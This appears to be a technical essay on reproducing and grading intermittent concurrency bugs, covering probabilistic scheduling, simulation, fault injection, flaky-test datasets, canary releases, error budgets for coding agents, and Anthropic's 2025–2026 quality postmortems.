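Probabilistic concurrency testing (PCT) runs a program's steps in random orders, chosen in a way that guarantees a minimum chance of finding a bug. In *A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs*, Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues (2010) base the guarantee on the bug's depth, d, which is the smallest number of ordering constraints ("this step before that one") enough to cause the failure.

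The lost deposit has depth 2, because it needs both of these constraints:

- A reads the balance before B writes it.
- B reads the balance before A writes it.

Either constraint alone also holds in one of the correct orders.

For a program with n threads and at most k steps, PCT does the following on each run:

1. It gives every thread a random priority and always runs the highest-priority thread that can proceed.
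2. It picks d − 1 steps at random. When the run reaches one of them, it drops the current thread's priority below all the starting priorities.

The chance that a run finds a given bug of depth d is then at least

1 / (n × k^(d−1))

For the two deposits, n = 2, k = 4 and d = 2, so the guaranteed chance of triggering the failure is at least 1/8. The actual chance is 1/4. If A starts with the higher priority and the drop falls between A's read and A's write, A stops, B makes its whole deposit, and A then overwrites it. The other three positions for the drop don't cause the failure, and the same is true with A and B swapped. Eleven runs therefore give a 96 percent chance of seeing a failure that happens twice in a million pairs of deposits at the bank.

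Flipping a coin at each step would do even better here, with a 1/2 chance of finding the bug. But if a bug appears only when one thread takes 20 steps before the other starts, coin flips would find it in about one run in a million, while PCT would find it in half of its runs.

Burckhardt and colleagues ran several programs a million times with PCT and a million times under ordinary heavy load. The table shows how often each method triggered a known bug.

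| Program | Depth | Heavy load | PCT, measured | PCT, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFT, a numerical program | 1 | 6% | 50% | 50% |
| Pbzip2, a file compressor | 2 | 0 | 70% | 0.01% |
| Work-stealing queue | 2 | 0 | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Dryad, a data-processing system | 2 | 0 | 16% | 0.002% |

PCT usually beats its guarantee because most programs offer several ways to trigger the same bug.

The guarantee becomes very weak for large programs. Firefox ran 12 threads and about 3 million relevant steps, so the guaranteed chance of finding a bug of depth 2 is only 1 in 36 million. An evaluator should therefore test a small part of the program at a time. The guarantee also assumes that the test's inputs can trigger the bug. *Probabilistic Testing for Weak Memory Concurrency* (Gao, 2022) points out that it doesn't cover bugs that arise when compilers or processors reorder memory operations. The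 original tool made programs two to three times slower.

### Simulating a whole distributed system

Thread schedulers control a single program, but a failure like the DynamoDB outage depends on several. Deterministic simulation runs every server inside one process and replaces the clock, network, disks and random numbers with simulated versions. A starting number, the seed, determines every delay and fault, so the same seed always gives the same run. Simulated time can also jump ahead, which makes it practical to test for bugs that appear only after days of operation. FoundationDB, an open-source database, was designed to run in this kind of simulation.

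The main drawback of simulation is the engineering work, because no part of the software may bypass the simulator. The bank would need a simulated version of Heron, its message system. If the simulated Heron always delivered messages in order and the real one sometimes did not, the tests would miss every bug that depends on out-of-order delivery. Simulation also misses faults in the real operating system, disks and network.

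DDBench, the benchmark of bugs from distributed systems, uses a compromise that takes fewer resources. Yan and colleagues run real server programs side by side in one container. To make failures repeatable, they fix random seeds and the number of servers, and replace timed pauses with waits for a specific event. This setup leaves out faults in container networks and storage services, and any failure that appears only at production scale.

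Agents find these bugs hard even after the builders have made them repeatable. The table compares published SWE-bench Verified scores with results on DDBench's 31 hardest cases. In the last column, the agent also received material such as logs, stack traces and notes on the code.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | DDBench, symptom only | DDBench, with extra material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 51.6% | 64.5% |
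| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.6% | 41.9% | 58.1% |
| GLM 5 | 77.8% | 29.0% | 45.2% |
| GPT 5.4 | 77.0% | 41.9% | 67.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8% | 32.3% | 38.7% |
| GLM 4.7 | 73.8% | 9.7% | 48.4% |

Models that score within 7 points of each other on the ordinary benchmark are up to 42 points apart on DDBench. With only 31 cases, each DDBench score has a margin of error of up to 18 points, so much of the exact order could be chance. Only four of the 31 bugs are races, deadlocks or similar hazards, so the lower scores also reflect harder bugs in general. On those four, the average success rate of ten models rose from 30 to 75 percent with the extra material. Four bugs is a very small sample, but the result suggests that much of the difficulty is in getting evidence of what happened.

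### Injecting faults

Fault injection means deliberately causing a delay, a crash or a lost message at a chosen point. The pause in Enactor A that exposes the DynamoDB race is one example.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes five points at which to crash the software that runs agents, from before a job starts to after its result is safely stored. The same idea applies to payments. Suppose the bank's software sends a payment and crashes before recording it. After a restart, its records don't show whether the payment went out, so it may send the money twice. A random crash would seldom happen at that moment, but a test can force one there on every run. A good repair gives each payment an identifier so that the receiver can recognise a repeat.

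Fault injection finds only bugs triggered by the faults someone tries. If a program has 100 points where a fault can be injected and three kinds of fault, there are 300 single faults to test and nearly 45,000 pairs. The evaluator also has to decide beforehand which faults the software should survive. No patch can complete a transfer between two servers if every message between them is lost, so a test that required this would reject correct patches.

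### A dataset of repeatable flaky tests

In *A Dataset of Reproducible Flaky-Test Failures*, Rafi, Sumon and colleagues (2026) tried to make known flaky tests from open-source Java projects fail on demand, and succeeded with 1,115 of them.

| Why the test is flaky | How the researchers made it fail | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| It assumes an order that Java does not promise | shuffle the order and save the seed | 819 |
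| It depends on which tests ran earlier | run the tests in a saved order | 126 |
| It leaves data behind that breaks its next run | run it twice in a row | 125 |
| Timing | insert a pause | 36 |
| Unclassified | various attempts | 9 |

Another 216 tests did not compile. Of the 1,546 that did, 431 (28 percent) did not fail reliably. That percentage is weak evidence about timing bugs, because 421 of the 431 tests belonged to the first three categories.

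Timing failures took the most manual work. The researchers read the bug report and the developers' fix, worked out where a delay might trigger the failure, and added one there, lengthening it by a tenth of a second at a time until the test failed in all ten runs. A company with an undiagnosed bug has no fix to guide it.

One of the timing tests writes the same settings twice, stamps each output with the current time to the nearest second, and compares the two outputs. It fails only if the clock moves to a new second between the writes. A two-second pause between them makes it fail every time. The developers changed the test so that it no longer compares the times, and it then passes even with the pause.

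Rafi and colleagues include the pause in both the old and the repaired versions. This is a good model for grading agents, because a patch that passes with the pause in place has done more than make the failure rare. But a pause attached to a particular line may no longer work once an agent has rewritten the code. It is safer to attach the pause to an operation that any solution must perform, such as the database write.

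### Grading by repeated runs

Some failures resist all these methods, for instance because they depend on an outside service that the evaluator can't control. The remaining option is to run the test many times on the patched code. If the patch leaves a failure probability of p, the exact form of the rule of three gives the number of runs needed for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure:

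n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The table rounds the results up.

| Remaining failure probability | Runs needed | Time at ten seconds per run |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | under a minute |
| 10% | 29 | 5 minutes |
| 2% | 149 | 25 minutes |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 8 hours |
| 0.0002% | about 1.5 million | 173 days |

The evaluator should choose the number of runs based on the lowest failure rate after the patch that would still matter to the company. Suppose the original code fails in 2 percent of runs and the evaluator chooses 149 runs based on that rate. A partial fix that lowers the rate to 0.1 percent would still have an 86 percent chance of passing all 149. Yan and colleagues' instructions call for at least three runs when checking that a race no longer occurs in the fixed code. If the fixed code still failed in 2 percent of runs, three runs would miss the failure 94 percent of the time.

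The reference fix should first go through the same number of runs. If it ever fails, the test has another source of flakiness that could penalise correct patches. Some runs should also be on busy machines, since load triggers some failures.

### Scoring a partial fix

In the earlier formula p = c × f, c is the chance that the dangerous conditions arise and f is the chance of failure once they do. A partial fix that shortens the time between the read and the write lowers c but leaves f at 1, because a deposit still disappears every time the scheduler forces both reads to happen before either write. Holding a lock from the read to the write lowers f to 0. A benchmark can measure f directly by forcing both reads to come first, and it should count the bug as fixed only if the patch never fails under those conditions.

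The benchmark can report the improvement under normal conditions separately, as

reduction = 1 − (p after the patch / p before it)

If the test failed in 20 of 1,000 runs before the patch and 2 of 1,000 after it, the estimated reduction in the failure rate is 90 percent. With only two failures after the patch, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 64 to 99 percent, even if the original failure rate is exactly 2 percent.

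A large reduction in a bug's failure rate is useful in an emergency, especially if the agent says the cause remains. But a benchmark should not average such reductions into its main score, because an agent that halves every failure rate and repairs nothing would then score the same as one that completely repairs half the bugs.

If nobody can trigger the failure on demand, the grader cannot confirm that the cause is gone, so it should report the number of clean runs and the failure rate those runs rule out.

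### A complete task: the lost deposit

The builders write a short test that opens an account with 100 euros, starts deposits of 50 and 30 on two threads, and checks for a balance of 180. They run it under a controlled scheduler that can switch threads at every read and write of the balance. On the old code, four of the six possible orders of those reads and writes fail. The reference fix holds one lock from the read to the write, and every order that can still occur passes.

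The agent gets the old code, a day of logs and a bug report like this: "About two balances a day are too low by exactly one deposit. There are no errors in the logs. Find the cause and fix it without changing how other programs call the deposit function." The report doesn't mention threads or locks. Yan and colleagues similarly remove function names and hints about the repair from their task descriptions. In a second version of the task, the agent also gets the failing test and one order of operations that makes it fail. The difference between the two success rates shows how much of the difficulty comes from reproducing the bug.

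The agent never sees the grader's schedules, which must work with any correct fix. When a test pauses A after its read, the scheduler has to detect that B is waiting for A and let A continue, as Fray does. A test that kept A paused until B finished would hang on a correct lock, because B cannot finish until A does, and would reject a good patch. The hidden tests also run two transfers in opposite directions between the same accounts, in case new locks cause a deadlock, and run the weekly batch job alongside a deposit.

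The grader runs the deposit test repeatedly under PCT with secret seeds. If the patched code has two threads and at most 20 steps, each run has at least a 1 in 40 chance of finding a remaining bug of depth 2. At those odds, 119 runs give at least a 95 percent chance of finding it, and 300 runs give more than 99.9 percent. For a bug of depth 3, the guaranteed chance per run falls to 1 in 800, and reaching 95 percent takes 2,396 runs, which is still practical for such a short test.

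**A check on the grader.** Before using the task, the builders grade five patches whose quality they already know:

| Patch | One ordinary run | Race detector | Controlled schedules |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | almost always passes | reports a race | fails |
| Random delay before each deposit | almost always passes | reports a race | fails |
| Separate locks for the read and the write | almost always passes | reports nothing | fails |
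| One lock held from read to write | passes | reports nothing | passes |
| A single indivisible "add to balance" operation | passes | reports nothing | passes |

The third patch is the masking patch that a race detector misses, but the scheduler catches it by switching threads between the two locked steps. The last patch contains no lock, and the grader must still accept it. If any of the first three patches passes or either of the last two fails, the builders need to repair the grader.

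The evaluator then runs each agent several times from a fresh start to measure how much the agent itself varies between runs. If the builders set the task in the bank's ledger, with Heron and the internal logs, the task also tests whether the agent can work in private code.

### Injected and natural bugs

Building such tasks from real bugs is slow. Li and colleagues, who built the repair agent ConFixAgent, looked at five existing collections and found only code fragments without tests to run. Inserting artificial bugs into working programs is much faster, but critics object that these bugs differ from the ones programmers make by accident.

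RaceBench, a collection of 1,500 injected concurrency bugs, partly supports the objection. The injected code contained numbered variables and special trigger functions, which Zhang and colleagues had to rename so that their agent couldn't find the bugs by searching for those names. Some of the bugs appear only when certain variables hold rare values. These seem more contrived than the natural bugs in Lu and colleagues' sample, most of which needed only a few memory accesses to happen in a certain order. No tool found more than about 51 percent of RaceBench's bugs in five hours, partly because some bugs need inputs that the tools did not receive.

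Injected bugs can also rank tools differently from natural ones. Zhang and colleagues tested three scheduling methods on RaceBench that Li, Kang and colleagues also tried on Kafka, Lucene and Guava:

| Method | Injected bugs found (of 1,500) | Natural bugs found (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| SURW, which samples orders more evenly | 731 | 11 |
| Random choice at each step | 439 | 11 |
| PCT with d = 3 | 413 | 9 |

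SURW found two-thirds more injected bugs than random choice, but no more natural ones. A fourth method, partial-order sampling, found 17 of the 18 natural bugs, but Zhang and colleagues did not test it on RaceBench. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different programming languages, time limits and versions of SURW. The natural sample is also small, and it leaves out any bugs that none of the tools could find.

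These results concern tools that find bugs, and rankings of agents that repair them may be more stable. A benchmark could test this by ranking agents separately on injected and natural bugs and comparing the results. Until someone does, injected bugs are most useful for checking that a grader catches a known fault, and natural bugs are a safer basis for choosing an agent.

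## Measuring failures during and after release

Tests cover only the conditions someone thought to set up. In live use, software also meets real sequences of requests, full load, years of old data and months without a restart, and some intermittent bugs appear only under those conditions. According to *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's handbook for engineers who run live services, most incidents Google has seen begin when a team releases a new program version or configuration. A company can limit the damage by releasing a new version in stages.

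### Four stages of exposure

The new version can be a coding agent or the code that an agent has written. An agent's users are developers, and each change it makes is one trial. The code's users are customers, and each request is one trial. The same four stages work for both:

| Stage | Who gets the new version's output | What it can show | Usual delay | Harm risked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | nobody | crashes, and answers that differ from the old version's | hours to days | side effects, if the copy is not fully separate |
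| Canary release | a few percent of users or traffic | large rises in errors, crashes or waiting times | hours to days | failures for a small group |
| Controlled comparison | a larger group chosen at random | how much the failure rate has changed | weeks | failures for that whole group |
| Full release with monitoring | everyone | rare, slow and seasonal failures | weeks to years | failures for everyone until engineers undo the release |

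In shadow running, which Google calls traffic teeing, the new version receives a copy of live requests, and the system discards its answers. The bank would have to send the copied deposits to a separate ledger, or it would pay customers twice. Even a shared cache can distort the results, because the old version may already have loaded the data that the new one needs.

A company shadows a coding agent by giving it the same requests as the current agent and hiding its patches. *REAP* warns that the results are not reproducible, since the model's output and the surrounding systems change from run to run. Nobody merges the hidden patches, so they can't cause the production failures the company wants to count.

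A canary release puts some users at risk. In Google's example, a faulty version fails 20 percent of requests but receives only 5 percent of the traffic, so 1 percent of all requests fail. Engineers could easily overlook that 1 percent among other errors, so they need to count errors separately for each version. They should also compare the two versions over the same period. Comparing the new version on Monday with the old one on Sunday would mix the effect of the release with the difference between a working day and a weekend.

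A controlled comparison lasts long enough to measure smaller effects. For example, the bank could randomly assign each suitable ticket to the old or new agent, then count how many of each agent's changes engineers later revert.

Canary releases still leave most incidents to be handled at later stages. The navigation company Waze estimated that canaries could prevent a quarter of its incidents, according to Google Cloud's *Canary analysis*, which also promotes a canary tool.

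### How large a canary has to be

Suppose years of records show that 1 request in 100,000 fails, and a new version doubles that rate. The canary handles n requests, and engineers undo the release if at least c of them fail. They want no more than a 5 percent chance of rejecting an unchanged version, and at least an 80 percent chance of catching the doubled rate:

P(c or more failures, when the average is n/100,000) ≤ 0.05

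P(c or more failures, when the average is 2n/100,000) ≥ 0.80

For rare, independent failures, the Poisson distribution gives these probabilities. The smallest canary that meets both conditions has about 906,000 requests, with c = 15. An unchanged version would average 9 failures in that many requests, and the worse version 18.

The table shows the same calculation for other increases. The last column is for a hypothetical service that receives a million requests a day and sends 5 percent of them, or 50,000, to the canary.

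| New failure rate | Failures that stop the release | Requests needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the old rate | 2 | 30,000 | 14 hours |
| 5 times | 4 | 110,000 | 2 days |
| 2 times | 15 | 906,000 | 18 days |
| 1.5 times | 40 | 3 million | 60 days |

If the company had no records and split its traffic equally between the versions, detecting a doubling of the failure rate would take about 1.9 million requests in each group. Clustered failures also raise the number needed, because a customer who retries a broken request 20 times adds little more information than one who tries once.

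Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?*, a product page, describes a 1 percent canary as large enough to detect a fivefold rise in crashes. That is reasonable for common crashes. If 1 request in 1,000 normally crashes, about 1,100 requests are enough to detect the rise. If 1 in 100,000 crashes, it takes about 110,000 requests, or 11 days for a 1 percent canary on a service that handles 1 million requests a day.

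Few companies can wait that long for each change. Google advises running one canary at a time because overlapping canaries are hard to tell apart. With 20 releases a day, each canary gets 72 minutes and about 2,500 requests, enough to detect a rise in a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 only if the rise is about 64-fold or more. Agents make this worse by producing more changes. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the increase led Spotify to review its testing, monitoring and capacity for undoing releases. Putting several changes into each release would allow longer canaries but make it harder to find the change that caused a failure.

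A short canary can also miss failures for reasons other than rarity:

- **No error message.** A lost deposit doesn't raise the error rate, so the bank needs software that checks every balance. Even then, collecting the 1.5 million clean pairs of deposits needed to rule out the bank's bug would take 30 days at 50,000 pairs a day.
- **Light load.** Google notes that conflicts over locks and database writes typically appear only under heavy load. A canary that runs at night may never meet them.
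- **Slow or seasonal triggers.** A memory leak may take weeks to cause a crash, and a fault in the bank's weekly batch job can't appear on a day when the job doesn't run.
- **Two updated copies.** Some faults need two requests that both run the new code. If a 5 percent canary picks requests at random, only 1 pair in 400 meets that condition. The bank can avoid this by assigning whole accounts to one version.
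- **Trouble elsewhere.** A fault in recovery code stays hidden until another service fails, as EC2's did until the AWS outage of October 2025.

### Error budgets as limits on an agent

An error budget is the amount of failure a service may have in a given period. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* defines it as 1 minus the reliability target, so a target of 99.99 percent leaves a budget of 0.01 percent. Developers may release new features while some of the budget is left. Once it is used up, they may release only urgent fixes until the service recovers or a new month begins.

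At a million pairs of deposits a day, the bank would have a monthly budget of about 3,000 failures. A version that fails 20 percent of the time would use all of it within 22 minutes of a full release, or in about 7 hours as a canary receiving 5 percent of traffic. But the lost-update bug, at two failures a day, would use only 2 percent of the budget each month. The bank therefore needs a separate, much smaller budget for wrong balances.

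Error budgets could also decide what an agent may do without a person's approval. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time, with no credit carried over from one class to another, and keeping some actions under human approval permanently. A policy for the bank might look like this, with invented thresholds:

| State of the budget | What the agent may do |
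|---|---|
| More than half left | merge low-risk changes and start canaries that stop automatically |
| Less than half left | propose changes, with a person approving each release |
| Spent, or one wrong balance traced to the agent | work only on fixes that a person approves |
| Any state | never change locks, the ledger or these limits without approval |

The release system has to enforce the policy. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that a change can still run after a review has recorded a rejection.

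An unused error budget is weak evidence for giving an agent more freedom. By the rule of three, 500 changes without an incident are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.6 percent, and an intermittent bug in one of those changes may not have caused a failure yet. The bank also needs to record which agent made each change, because human mistakes and broken hardware use up the same budget.

### Anthropic's three bugs of August 2025

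In August and early September 2025, three bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure intermittently made Claude's answers worse. In *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), the company explains why its existing benchmarks, spot checks and small canary groups gave no clear warning.

From 5 August, Anthropic mistakenly sent about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming version that could read much longer texts. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16 percent in the worst hour, on 31 August. A user's later messages tended to go to the same server as the earlier ones, so some people had a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and finished distributing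 the fix on 18 September.

**Corrupted text.** A language model chooses each token, or short piece of text, by its probability. On 25 August, Anthropic introduced a wrong setting on its TPUs, one of the three kinds of chip that run Claude. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English answer or syntax errors in code. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

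**The best token goes missing.** This bug had a longer history:

1. In December 2024, engineers found that the most probable token sometimes vanished from the list. Parts of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and other parts used 32-bit numbers, so they could disagree about which token was the most probable. The engineers added a workaround.
2. In late August 2025, they rewrote the code to fix the disagreement and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer necessary.
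3. The workaround had also been hiding a fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. The fault affected a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. For some combinations of model settings and number of requests processed together, the method returned completely wrong results.

The workaround had accidentally masked a bug. That bug was also a Heisenbug in Lindsay's original sense, because its behaviour changed when engineers turned on debugging tools. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic reversed the change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September. It did the same for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although engineers could not reproduce the bug there. It then switched to an exact method, which is slightly less efficient.

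According to the postmortem, the evaluations missed these problems partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, and partly because the scores were noisy. For a rough estimate of the effect on a benchmark, suppose Claude normally solves 60 percent of a set of one-request tasks, and every misrouted request fails. Misrouting 0.8 percent of requests would then lower the score by about 0.5 points. Bjarnason and colleagues saw larger differences, of 2.2 to 6.0 points, between runs of an unchanged agent. At the 16 percent peak, the score would fall by almost 10 points, but only in a test that used the affected live servers during that hour.

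User complaints were a better signal but a confusing one, because the three bugs overlapped and caused different symptoms on different hardware. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic had no clear way to connect them with that day's traffic change.

Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better separate working systems from broken ones, and said it would run them continuously on its live systems. It added a check for unexpected characters to its release process and promised better tools for investigating user reports. It also denied ever lowering quality because of demand or server load. All these figures come from Anthropic, so outsiders can't confirm how many answers the bugs affected.

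### A second postmortem in April 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* described three more changes that had made its coding agent worse. Two were decisions Anthropic later regretted. On 4 March, it lowered the default amount of reasoning to shorten waiting times, then reversed this on 7 April after complaints. On 16 April, it told the model to keep its messages short. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3 percent drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction after four days.

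The other change contained a bug. From 26 March, Claude Code was supposed to discard old reasoning once when a user returned to a session that had been idle for more than an hour. Instead, it discarded reasoning on every later turn as well, so the agent repeatedly lost the record of why it had made earlier edits. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff.

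The bug looked random to users, but a test that moved the clock forward by more than an hour and then sent several messages should have exposed it. It was harder to reproduce by hand because an unrelated display change suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to confirm the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April.

Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the exact version that customers get. Changes that might reduce the model's intelligence will also go out gradually, with a waiting period before they reach more users.

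The company later used two models to review the code changes that had introduced the bug. Opus 4.7 found it when given all the relevant repositories, and Opus 4.6 did not. This is only one bug, and the engineers already knew which changes to examine. A reviewer in daily use also has to avoid false alarms on thousands of harmless changes.

### What field data show about AI-written code

Anthropic's two postmortems and AWS's account of its October 2025 outage do not specify whether a person or an AI wrote the faulty code. These reports document intermittent failures in private systems, but they cannot show whether AI makes such failures more common. Evidence on that question comes mainly from surveys and counts of code changes.

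DORA, a research programme at Google, surveys technology workers about their use of AI and how well their teams deliver software. *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) found that people who had adopted AI more fully reported more unstable delivery, meaning that more releases needed urgent repair or led to unplanned work. In the 2024 survey, each 25 percent increase in AI adoption was associated with an estimated 7.2 percent increase in instability and a 1.5 percent fall in the amount of software delivered. By 2025, greater adoption was associated with more software delivered, but the link with instability remained. Google also looked for evidence that AI adoption made instability less harmful and found none.

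The survey provides little evidence about coding agents, because 61 percent of respondents never used AI in a mode that works without close supervision. It measures adoption by how much people rely on AI, trust it and readily turn to it, rather than by counting AI-written changes. Harvey, of DORA, told TechTarget that it was no surprise to see speed improve before stability. Speed may improve first, but a survey taken at one moment cannot test whether it does.

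*AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a JetBrains study in which teams described pressure on code reviews and worries about reliability, but these are opinions rather than failure counts.

Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring developers' work, includes its own data from software teams in *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*. Developers with AI assistants completed 21 percent more tasks and merged 98 percent more pull requests, but their organisations' overall delivery figures did not improve. These figures, like Spotify's, measure how much the volume of changes has grown. If the volume doubles, the failure rate per change has to halve to keep the number of incidents the same.

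Dauginis and Chen write in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* that CloudKitchens has not yet seen code quality fall as AI writes more of its code, and they credit careful human inspection. The company uses canaries for more than 80 percent of its service releases. Other companies may not be able to inspect code as carefully if their reviewers are already under pressure.

None of these sources compares how often engineers revert AI-written and human-written changes, or how often each kind causes an incident.

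**Outages blamed on AI.** A news report that AI wrote the code behind an outage is weak evidence about AI's failure rate, even if the report is accurate. If AI writes 80 percent of a company's changes and is exactly as reliable as its engineers, about 80 percent of the outages that come from code changes will involve AI-written code. Let a be the share of changes that AI writes and s its share of the outages. Its failure rate relative to people's is then

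r = [s / (1 − s)] × [(1 − a) / a]

If AI writes 80 percent of the changes and its changes account for 90 percent of the outages, r = 9 × 0.25 = 2.25, so AI changes cause outages at more than twice the rate of human changes. A list of AI-related outages gives neither a nor s.

### Why simple comparisons mislead

Even accurate revert rates can point the wrong way if people and agents do different work. In this invented example, the bank gives its agent mostly routine changes:

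| | Routine changes reverted | Ledger changes reverted | All changes reverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 18 of 900 (2%) | 8 of 100 (8%) | 26 of 1,000 (2.6%) |
| People | 4 of 400 (1%) | 30 of 600 (5%) | 34 of 1,000 (3.4%) |

The agent does worse on both kinds of work but looks better overall, because it handles few of the difficult ledger changes.

Comparing failure rates between teams can make AI-written code look more or less reliable than it is. A team that adopts agents early may have unusually good tests, or it may be behind schedule and willing to take risks. A team with good monitoring may revert more changes simply because it notices more faults. If engineers check AI-written code more strictly than each other's, a low incident rate partly reflects the stricter review. Comparing users with non-users is also getting harder. DX, which sells engineering metrics, puts AI adoption in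 the industry at more than 90 percent since early 2026, and the few teams that still avoid AI are probably unusual in other ways.

The bank could remove much of this confounding by assigning suitable tickets at random to an agent or a person within each team and kind of work. Reviewers would apply the same rules to every change, ideally without knowing who wrote it. As with races, detecting a small difference in failure rates would take thousands of changes in each group. The bank would also have to follow the changes for months, because customers may not notice an intermittent bug until long after its release.
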